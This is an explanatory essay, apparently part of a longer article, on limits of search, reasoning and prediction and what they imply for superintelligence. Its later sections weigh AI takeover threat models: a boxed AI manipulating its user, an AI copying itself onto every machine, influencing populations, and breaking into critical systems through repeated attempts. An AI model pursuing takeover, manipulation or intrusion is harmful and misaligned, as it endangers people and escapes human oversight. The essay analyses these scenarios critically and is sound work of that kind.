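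Errors can grow as a search passes evaluations back up the game tree. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, consider an evaluation that scores a win as a loss, or the reverse, with probability $e$. Suppose $e$ is 10% and a position has two available moves. If both moves win, looking one move ahead gives the wrong result only when both evaluations are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. If only one move wins, the error rate is 9%. But if both moves lose, one wrong evaluation is enough to make the position look winning, so the error rate is $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$. With five losing moves it is 41%. Whether a deeper search helps therefore depends on how often each kind of position comes up.

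*Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) compared two games with identical moves. The players take turns cutting a board into strips and keeping one strip, until a single square remains and decides the winner. In the first game, each square is a win or a loss at random. In the second, squares reached by similar moves tend to have similar values. Nau measured how often minimax preferred a winning move to a losing one, which a coin toss would do half the time. These are the results for boards with five choices per turn and seven moves left.

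| Moves searched | Unrelated squares | Related squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

On boards with unrelated squares, the program played worse when it searched five times as deep, but searching one move deeper still made it play perfectly. With only two choices per turn, deeper search helped in both games.

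Chess is more like the second game, since a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. It can also end suddenly, and a search that finds a checkmate doesn't need a rough evaluation of that position. *Learning to Play* (2026) accordingly describes the pathology as infrequent in practice. But Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found it in parts of all three real games they tested. Zuckerman and colleagues put this at 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in chess endgames and 19.7% in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game for one person. In kalah, an African board game, the effect appeared throughout when players had enough moves to choose from. Zuckerman and colleagues also built a version of minimax that tracks its likely error and ignores the deeper search where that error would grow, and it showed no pathology in their tests.

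Monte Carlo tree search, which averages the results of simulated games, has a similar problem. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested its UCT version on artificial two-player games. They varied the "critical rate", the probability that a move other than the designated best one turns a won position into a lost one. At a critical rate of 100%, simulating more games eventually made UCT's choices worse at every setting they tried. At 50%, the problem almost disappeared.

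Averaging causes this because, far enough down the tree, the share of winning positions is nearly the same after a good first move as after a bad one. If the search spreads its effort evenly, the two averages become almost equal, even if it evaluates every position perfectly. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved this for searches that explore extremely widely. For 10,000 simulated games, their theorem requires an exploration constant of about 233,000, while a common choice is 1.4. However, they also found the effect in experiments with constants far below 233,000. In 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, the estimated critical rate was above 90%. This makes the artificial games seem closer to real ones, but it doesn't show that UCT plays chess worse when given more time.

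### Language models that reason for longer

Language models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning takes more computation. Longer reasoning usually improves accuracy, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks constructed so that it lowers accuracy. In one task, the model reads about an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant probabilities, and must say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all such questions right without extended reasoning but only about 85% to 90% with long reasoning.

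Another task, closer to ordinary decisions under uncertainty, required models to predict students' grades from information such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Showing it examples of students with their real grades largely fixed this. Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests.

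In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect on standard tests of mathematics, science and programming. They cut off the reasoning of six open-weight models at many points and sampled 16 answers at each point. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after accuracy had reached its highest measured level, and final accuracy was 9 percentage points below that level.

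The optimizer's curse affects this measurement too, because the peak is the highest of many noisy estimates. Suppose a model's true accuracy stayed at 50% throughout, and we measured it 30 times, using 16 answers each time. The highest measurement would average about 75%, so accuracy would appear to drop by 25 points even though it never changed. Some of the reported 9-point gap is therefore probably noise. On one set of mathematics problems the gap was only 1.8 points, which suggests that most of the extra reasoning there was wasteful rather than harmful.

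Comparing long answers with short ones can also mislead, because models write more when a problem is hard. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that longer answers are less accurate but notes that their length reflects difficulty and uncertainty. Longer reasoning may still reduce accuracy even when questions aren't difficult, because errors can accumulate, a proposed mechanism that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) discusses. If each further step has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake that the model never catches, only about 37% of chains will get through 100 further steps without one.

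Other recent evidence favors more reasoning. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) ran 11 models at different thinking levels on 820 new problems. Several model families gained 0.6 to 0.9 on a logarithmic scale of ability, roughly enough to raise a score of 50% to between 65% and 71%. The gains shrank as reasoning got longer. One model's raw score fell slightly at the highest setting because 2.3% of its responses failed, but the decline disappeared after a correction for missing answers.

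More effort also improved forecasts of real events. In *FutureSim* (2026), GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its reasoning effort increased to the second-highest setting, but did not improve further at the highest. It also used its tools much more at the higher settings, so some of the gain may have come from finding more information.

Training also affects whether longer reasoning helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes audio models that performed worse or no better when they reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning steps as well as correct answers, longer reasoning helped, up to a point.

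*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes producing a longer chain of reasoning from two other ways to use more computation, sampling many complete answers and searching over partial ones. Sampling more answers can also make decisions worse. On a yes-or-no question, if each answer is independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 101 answers is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 2% of the time.

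### When thinking has a price

So far, computing has been free. In practice it takes time, energy or money, so even a calculation that improves a decision may not be worth doing. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action with a value of its own:

$$E\Big[\max_a \hat V_{\text{after}}(a)\Big] - \max_a \hat V_{\text{now}}(a) - \text{cost}.$$

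Here $\hat V_{\text{now}}(a)$ is the current estimate of the value of action $a$, and $\hat V_{\text{after}}(a)$ is the estimate after the computation. If the estimates are correct averages given what the program knows, the first term is never smaller than the second, so only the cost can make the value negative. The definition resembles Howard's value of information, but the computation may reveal only consequences of facts the program already has.

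In *I Don't Want to Think about It Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) model a decision-maker who chooses a program instead of an action, with a payoff that depends on both the program's answer and the resources it uses. In one example, a person earns $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. Without a computer, passing is sensible for all but easy numbers, even though the correct answer follows from arithmetic.

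In another example, a valuable secret is locked in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. A decision-maker who learns the first 20 digits learns nothing about the secret, so the ordinary value of information of those digits seems to be zero. But knowing them reduces the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million, which could make opening the safe practical.

Halpern and Pass also describe someone who guesses a hidden bit from a series of signals and pays to read each one. We can adapt this to a program that chooses between two moves, one right and one wrong, and earns $1 for choosing the right one. Each run of a quick calculation costs 3 cents and has an independent 70% chance of favoring the right move.

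| Rule | Chance of the right move | Average number of runs | Average earnings after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 50.0% | 0 | 50.0 cents |
| Run it once | 70.0% | 1 | 67.0 cents |
| Majority of 3 | 78.4% | 3 | 69.4 cents |
| Majority of 11 | 92.2% | 11 | 59.2 cents |
| Stop when one move leads by 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 | 74.1 cents |
| Stop when one move leads by 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 | 73.5 cents |

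The best rule is to stop when one move leads by 2. Waiting for a lead of 3 gives the right move more often, but the penalty for the extra runs outweighs the benefit. Without that penalty, it would always be better to continue.

### Deciding how long to decide

To use the value of a computation to decide when to stop, a program must first compute that value. Working out whether that is worthwhile would take yet another computation, and so on without end.

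A common shortcut is to consider only the next computation and stop if it isn't worth its cost. In the example, this means stopping after the first run. If a second run agrees with the first, the choice stays the same, and if it disagrees, the two moves are tied. On average, the chance of choosing correctly doesn't improve, so the second run seems to waste 3 cents. But a program that stops there earns 67 cents, 7 cents less than under the best rule, because the shortcut leaves out the benefit of being able to continue after the second run.

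Russell and others later proposed a different standard called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that fits on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment, counting the time each one takes. That time includes any spent deciding how long to compute, so a simple stopping rule can be optimal even if the program never checks whether the rule is worth using.

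This standard avoids the endless regress inside the program, but a designer still has to find the program. For the two moves, the designer can work out the rule once and use it many times. In general, the search may be impossible in practice. A machine with room for a 1,000-bit program allows about $10^{301}$ candidates. One of them must be at least as good as all the others, but testing them one by one would take far too long, so the designer also has to decide when to stop searching.

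## What do these limits imply for claims about superintelligence?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that is far better than people at almost every intellectual task. Even with unlimited computing power, it could not predict a fair lottery or learn a slot machine's odds without seeing it pay out. Writers disagree about what follows from such limits. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that some systems are impossible to predict for long, which limits what intelligence can do. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman) goes further, concluding that an AI would have little advantage over people in long-term planning. *Complexity no Bar to AI* (Gwern) argues that the limits of computation show at most that nobody is omnipotent.

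Three questions about a superintelligence are separate: whether it would know nearly everything in advance, whether it would be much more capable than people, and whether it would be dangerous. The best chess programs can't calculate most games to the end, but no person can beat them. A virus can kill millions of people even though it has no knowledge.

### Does anyone claim omniscience?

Heninger and Johnson write that people often implicitly assume a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power, but they don't name anyone who defends this view. A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), gives an extreme version in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its user's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories that can kill everyone. In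 a footnote, the page reports finding no written example of this story and relying on "oral tradition".

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and for which nothing would be uncertain. This intelligence had complete data and an unlimited ability to analyze it, but more computation improves only the ability to analyze data. Even AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, starts without knowing what environment it is in.

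Some writers who think a superintelligence could take over the world explicitly reject the idea that it would be omniscient. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, compares the idea to fictional masterminds who prepare for every contingency, and calls a single plan of that kind "surely impossible". Gwern writes that I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, who developed the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence, never claimed that it matters only if the growth is unlimited. Some people may still believe that a superintelligence would be omniscient, but refuting them does little to refute the more common claim that an AI could get far enough ahead of people to take control.

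### Ceilings on foresight

Heninger and Johnson base their argument on chaos, in which small measurement errors grow exponentially. This growth makes a pinball's path unpredictable after about a dozen bounces. They imagine a superintelligence that can have any amount of computing power and memory but must obey the laws of physics, so any limit on its abilities also applies to weaker systems.

AI Impacts compares tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball. Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence could hardly do better. Chess leaves a lot of room above human skill, and computers have been better than the best people since 1997. No one, however intelligent, can plan many bounces ahead in pinball, so a superintelligence would have little advantage there, except by reacting faster or steering the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board.

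The argument rules out omniscience for any system with imperfect measurements. It has weaker implications for skill, because many decisions don't require predicting individual events. A casino can't predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but it knows that £1 bets on red earn it an average of 2.7p each on a single-zero wheel. After 10,000 such bets, its expected profit is £270, with a standard deviation of £100, so the chance that it has lost money is only about 1 in 300. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, but they add that in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably, so even this kind of forecast fails.

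The human brain may be partly chaotic in this way. AI Impacts reports that chaos in neurons typically amplifies errors on a time scale of less than a second, so even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would soon diverge from the original. An AI could not test an argument on a simulated copy of someone and count on the real person responding the same way. However, people use rules of thumb to predict each other's behavior every day without simulating neurons, and an AI could do the same.

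Barak and Edelman apply a similar argument to companies and countries. Forecasts become less accurate over longer horizons, until they are no better than a simple rule of thumb and extra intelligence adds little value. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect AI engineers to be extremely useful, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human one with AI advisers.

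Their evidence is a set of cognitive test scores for Swedish men, taken from army entrance examinations.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
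| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. AI Impacts suggests that they don't because leaders also need qualities such as charisma, and selecting for those leaves less room to select for intelligence. The table also contains evidence against Barak and Edelman's argument, since average scores among chief executives rise with the size of the firm, although larger firms presumably involve more people and more complicated plans. But data on people who score about one standard deviation above average can't show what an ability far beyond the human range would be worth.

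### How close are people to the ceiling?

A limit on prediction matters for comparing a superintelligence with people only if people are already close to that limit. Sotala sees no reason to think they are. The size of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of nerve signals all limit human intelligence, and it would be a coincidence if these limits fell exactly where further intelligence stops being useful. The argument from chaos also has to be consistent with what people have already achieved in the same chaotic world, such as landing on the Moon.

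Sotala's main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest that identified a group of unusually accurate "superforecasters". They predicted events 300 days ahead as accurately as other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. If chaos had been the main obstacle, this would have required far more precise measurements. For example, suppose that a forecast stays useful for 100 days if its initial error is 1% of the tolerable error. The error then grows 100-fold every 100 days, so a 300-day forecast would need an initial error of one millionth of the tolerable error, which is 10,000 times smaller. The superforecasters didn't have measurements anywhere near that precise, so the other participants were probably limited by how they used the available information. The result doesn't show how much more accurate than the superforecasters a forecaster could be.

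Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI has very little room to outperform people in many areas, because people are already close to the limit and most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves. They made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

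### Forecasting contests in 2026

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores up to December 2026. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
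|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The difference in summer 2026 was much too small to be statistically significant. The reported p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so we can't tell from the contest which team was better, but we can rule out a gap like the one in 2025. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

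A second comparison, ForecastBench, gave a similar result in July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reports that a system from the company Cassi was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. The Metaculus result doesn't have this weakness, because its professionals competed in the same season as the bots.

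A harder test is whether a forecaster can beat the market price. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current price for each market question, so they can always copy it. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the forecasters with enough results to test did worse than the price. None reliably beat it after a correction for the large number of tests. Without that correction, about 12 out of 500 forecasters who were exactly as good as the price would look significantly better by luck at the usual threshold. These results suggest that there may be little room to improve on the market price for these questions. But a price combines the information of many traders, so AI could fail to beat it and still be better than any one person.

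Some companies report beating the markets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. By Ville's inequality, a trader betting at fair odds has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever multiplying their money that much. Such a gain is strong evidence of skill if only a few traders tried, but if a million had each started with $35 and bet at fair odds, luck alone could have produced up to 17 such successes on average.

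Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction therefore still holds, but only barely. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the LessWrong forum, describes their predictions as already falsified or about to be, which is premature for forecasting. Equal scores could mean that people and AI have reached the same ceiling, or that AI is overtaking people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, expects the latter. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close and still have flaws that look fairly easy to fix, such as trouble reading some web pages.

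Even if accuracy has a ceiling near the human level, AI can reach it much faster. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast of whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, and got a probability of 7% in five minutes. A second AI system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. An organization that can buy thousands of such forecasts has an advantage over one that must convene a panel of experts for each question, even if no single forecast is more accurate.

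### Persuasion

The ceiling on persuasion is harder to judge, because the arguments about it rest mostly on analogy. Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence helps much with persuasion, and point out how hard it is to talk a child out of a toy. AI Impacts suggests that the ceiling on manipulation might be fairly low, and that simulating the listener's brain would not be the way to reach it. An obvious check would be to examine the most effective brainwashing people have practiced on each other, but AI Impacts had not yet done this.

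Sotala cites evidence that AI could learn a lot about its listeners. By 2015, programs could use people's Facebook likes to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. But this doesn't show that AI could use what it learns to change people's minds.

A persuader also doesn't need to know how any particular listener will respond. Suppose one message persuades 3% of its readers and a better one persuades 4%. If each is sent to a million people, the better message persuades 10,000 more, even if nobody can predict who they will be. Chaos in the brain may therefore protect one person from a precisely planned manipulation without protecting a population from influence on average. Such chaos counts against the story of the AI in the box because that story depends on how one person reacts to one remark.

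Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns only persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that collected more donations than professional fundraisers would not clearly refute it, since many donors are glad to have given.

### Steering needs less foresight than predicting

If an agent can act, it can also deal with chaos by correcting errors before they grow. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we will predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones.

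Pinball shows the difference between prediction and control. Suppose a player can measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimeter, and each bounce multiplies the error by five. Without touching the ball, the player can predict only about three bounces before the error reaches 2 cm. But if the player can measure the ball again after each bounce and nudge it back on course as accurately as the measurement allows, the error never exceeds half a millimeter. The player can then keep the ball on course for as long as the corrections continue, while predicting only one bounce ahead.

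Many plans can succeed without a full forecast if they can be changed along the way. A ship's captain doesn't need to know the wind three weeks from now, as long as the crew can adjust the sails, and strong game players win without knowing from the first move how the game will go. Sotala makes the same point about a superintelligence, which couldn't work out a complete plan for world conquest in advance but might adapt to events faster than its opponents.

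Steering is also limited, because it requires up-to-date measurements, some means of acting, and enough time to act before the error grows too large. AI Impacts notes that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their efforts every day. If an AI loses contact with what it is steering, its influence fades as the errors grow. Opponents can also make themselves hard to steer by choosing at random, as in rock-paper-scissors, though few real conflicts offer such a simple and safe policy.

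### Does complexity theory keep AI weak?

Gwern reconstructs a different argument for ceilings, based on computational complexity, as follows. Most important problems are NP-hard or worse, so anyone can solve only small instances. Better agents can therefore solve only slightly larger instances, which brings only slightly greater rewards, and these add up to only small consequences in the long run.

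The step about problem size is correct for exhaustive search, where a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more yes-or-no variables in the same time. But the argument fails if any step is wrong, and Gwern disputes each one.

One objection is that practical problems rarely require a perfect answer. The traveling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, is NP-hard, yet researchers found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is provably within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Another objection is that a slightly better answer can be worth a lot. If a shipping company keeps 3% of its revenue as profit, cutting its costs by 1.5% raises that profit by nearly half. People also face the same hard problems, so complexity alone gives them no advantage. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that robots could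 defeat humanity without solving every NP problem efficiently, as long as their imperfect methods were better than ours.

Some critics apply complexity arguments to the growth of intelligence. The writer Ramez Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design a successor only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ times as intelligent as those designers, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself and get a successor that is 100% as intelligent. The calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, which an AI might be able to increase.

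A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy makes the case more carefully. Over more than 30 years, chess programs' ratings rose roughly linearly even though computing power grew exponentially. If designing better machines follows the same pattern, self-improvement would be slow and there would be no intelligence explosion. The post presents this as plausible but unproven.

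These gains look smaller on some scales than on others. On the Elo scale used in chess, each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, if we ignore draws. A player 400 points ahead wins about 91% of games, and one 800 points ahead wins about 99%. Steady growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds. The data support the claim that each additional rating point takes more computation, but not the claim that the extra points have little effect on who wins.

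Naam described the traveling salesman problem and others like it as exponentially difficult. NP-hardness alone doesn't imply that, and such claims usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for formal support. OpenAI's model refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so arguments that need truly exponential difficulty have lost that support. Gwern had already listed the possibility that widely believed conjectures are false as a weakness of the complexity argument.

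Other arguments about limits still stand. Hoel's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* treats P ≠ NP as a fact about the real world, although it is unproved. The October proof of the Unique Games conjecture strengthened the case for limits, because several bounds on approximation now depend only on P ≠ NP. Planning problems that are provably intractable or undecidable remain so. The arguments from chaos and missing information never depended on computational hardness.

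AI systems found the 2026 proofs about linear programming and Unique Games. This also weakens the technologist Nathan Myhrvold's argument that because some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, people working at the frontier of such problems need not fear a lack of work. No program or mathematician can solve every mathematical problem, but a program can still be better than mathematicians at solving the problems they care about.

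### What a small edge is worth

Even a slight advantage in each decision could add up for a superintelligence. Gwern's example is a 2016 chess program rated 3358 playing Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. The program's expected score is 94% per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

A much smaller edge also grows. Suppose that one side wins each round with probability 55%, independently of the other rounds. In a contest decided by who wins more of $n$ rounds, with $n$ odd, its chance of winning is

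$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.55^k\, 0.45^{\,n-k},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose which $k$ rounds it wins. This is 55% for one round and about 84% for 101 rounds. The weaker side still wins about one contest in six after 101 rounds, so the edge takes a long time to become decisive.

The result depends heavily on the rules. If the stronger side has to win ten rounds in a row, its chance is $0.55^{10}$, or about 0.3%. This is closer to the story of the AI in the box, whose plan fails if any step fails. The result also assumes that the rounds are independent. If a single piece of luck decides all 101 rounds, the stronger side's chance stays at 55%.

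Starting resources matter too. Hoel's essay is about situations where no amount of intelligence is enough to win. A superintelligence playing chess with only its king and pawns would lose to an ordinary player with a full set of pieces. Hoel also thinks a 30-second head start in StarCraft, a strategy video game, would probably be enough for great human players to win consistently.

To put numbers on this, suppose that two sides have 100 units of resources between them. The loser of each round gives one unit to the winner, and they play until one side has nothing left. If the stronger side starts with $s$ units and wins each round with probability 55%, its chance of taking everything is

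$$\frac{1-(0.45/0.55)^s}{1-(0.45/0.55)^{100}}.$$

| Contest, with a 55% chance per round | Stronger side's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| One round | 55% |
| Most of 101 rounds | 84% |
| Most of 1,001 rounds | 99.9% |
| Ten rounds, all of which it must win | 0.3% |
| Until one side is ruined, starting with 1 unit against 99 | 18% |
| Until one side is ruined, starting with 5 units against 95 | 63% |

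Without an edge, the last two chances would be 1% and 5%. A side that starts with almost nothing will usually lose despite its edge, as Hoel expects, but with a twentieth of the resources it is more likely than not to win. The model is artificial, since the larger side in a real conflict would not agree to risk only one unit at a time and could often use its size to defeat the smaller side at once.

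### Danger without foresight

Hoel describes the real world as a game called "Conquer the World", in which a lone agent has to defeat every nation without dying. He argues that no strategy wins consistently, and asks how a superintelligence could do so if it can't predict next week's weather. The weather argument is weak because forecasts are useful a week ahead and an agent could choose a plan that works in any weather. A stronger argument is that superior intelligence doesn't by itself provide factories, soldiers or electricity.

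However, the argument assumes that the AI is alone and starts with little, like a chess player with only a king and pawns. Gwern points out that software can be copied onto every available machine, so there could be millions of equally capable agents. A commenter on Hoel's essay adds that people might voluntarily hand over control to an AI because it makes better decisions.

Barak and Edelman offer a different reason for optimism. An AI with long-term goals would face people with AI tools of their own, which could, for example, help make software much harder to hack. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the relevant comparison is with people who use AI, and that power over the environment matters, not intelligence. AI Impacts accepts that unpredictability narrows the gap between a superintelligence and people with AI tools, but doubts that the gap narrows enough for those people to compete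 effectively. Many things people do badly are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic situations. Nobody has data on a contest like this, so both positions rest on judgment.

None of these limits makes an AI harmless. Barak and Edelman point out that human actions already pose existential risks, and that people of doubtful moral judgment have controlled nuclear weapons. Those people had no special gift for prediction, which suggests that an AI could be dangerous without one.

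An attacker can even succeed by chance. Suppose that each attempt to break into a critical system has a 1% chance of working and that failed attempts have no consequences. After 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, although the attacker can't predict which attempt will work. If defenders detect half of the failed attempts and permanently stop the attacker after first detecting one, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds falls to about 2%.
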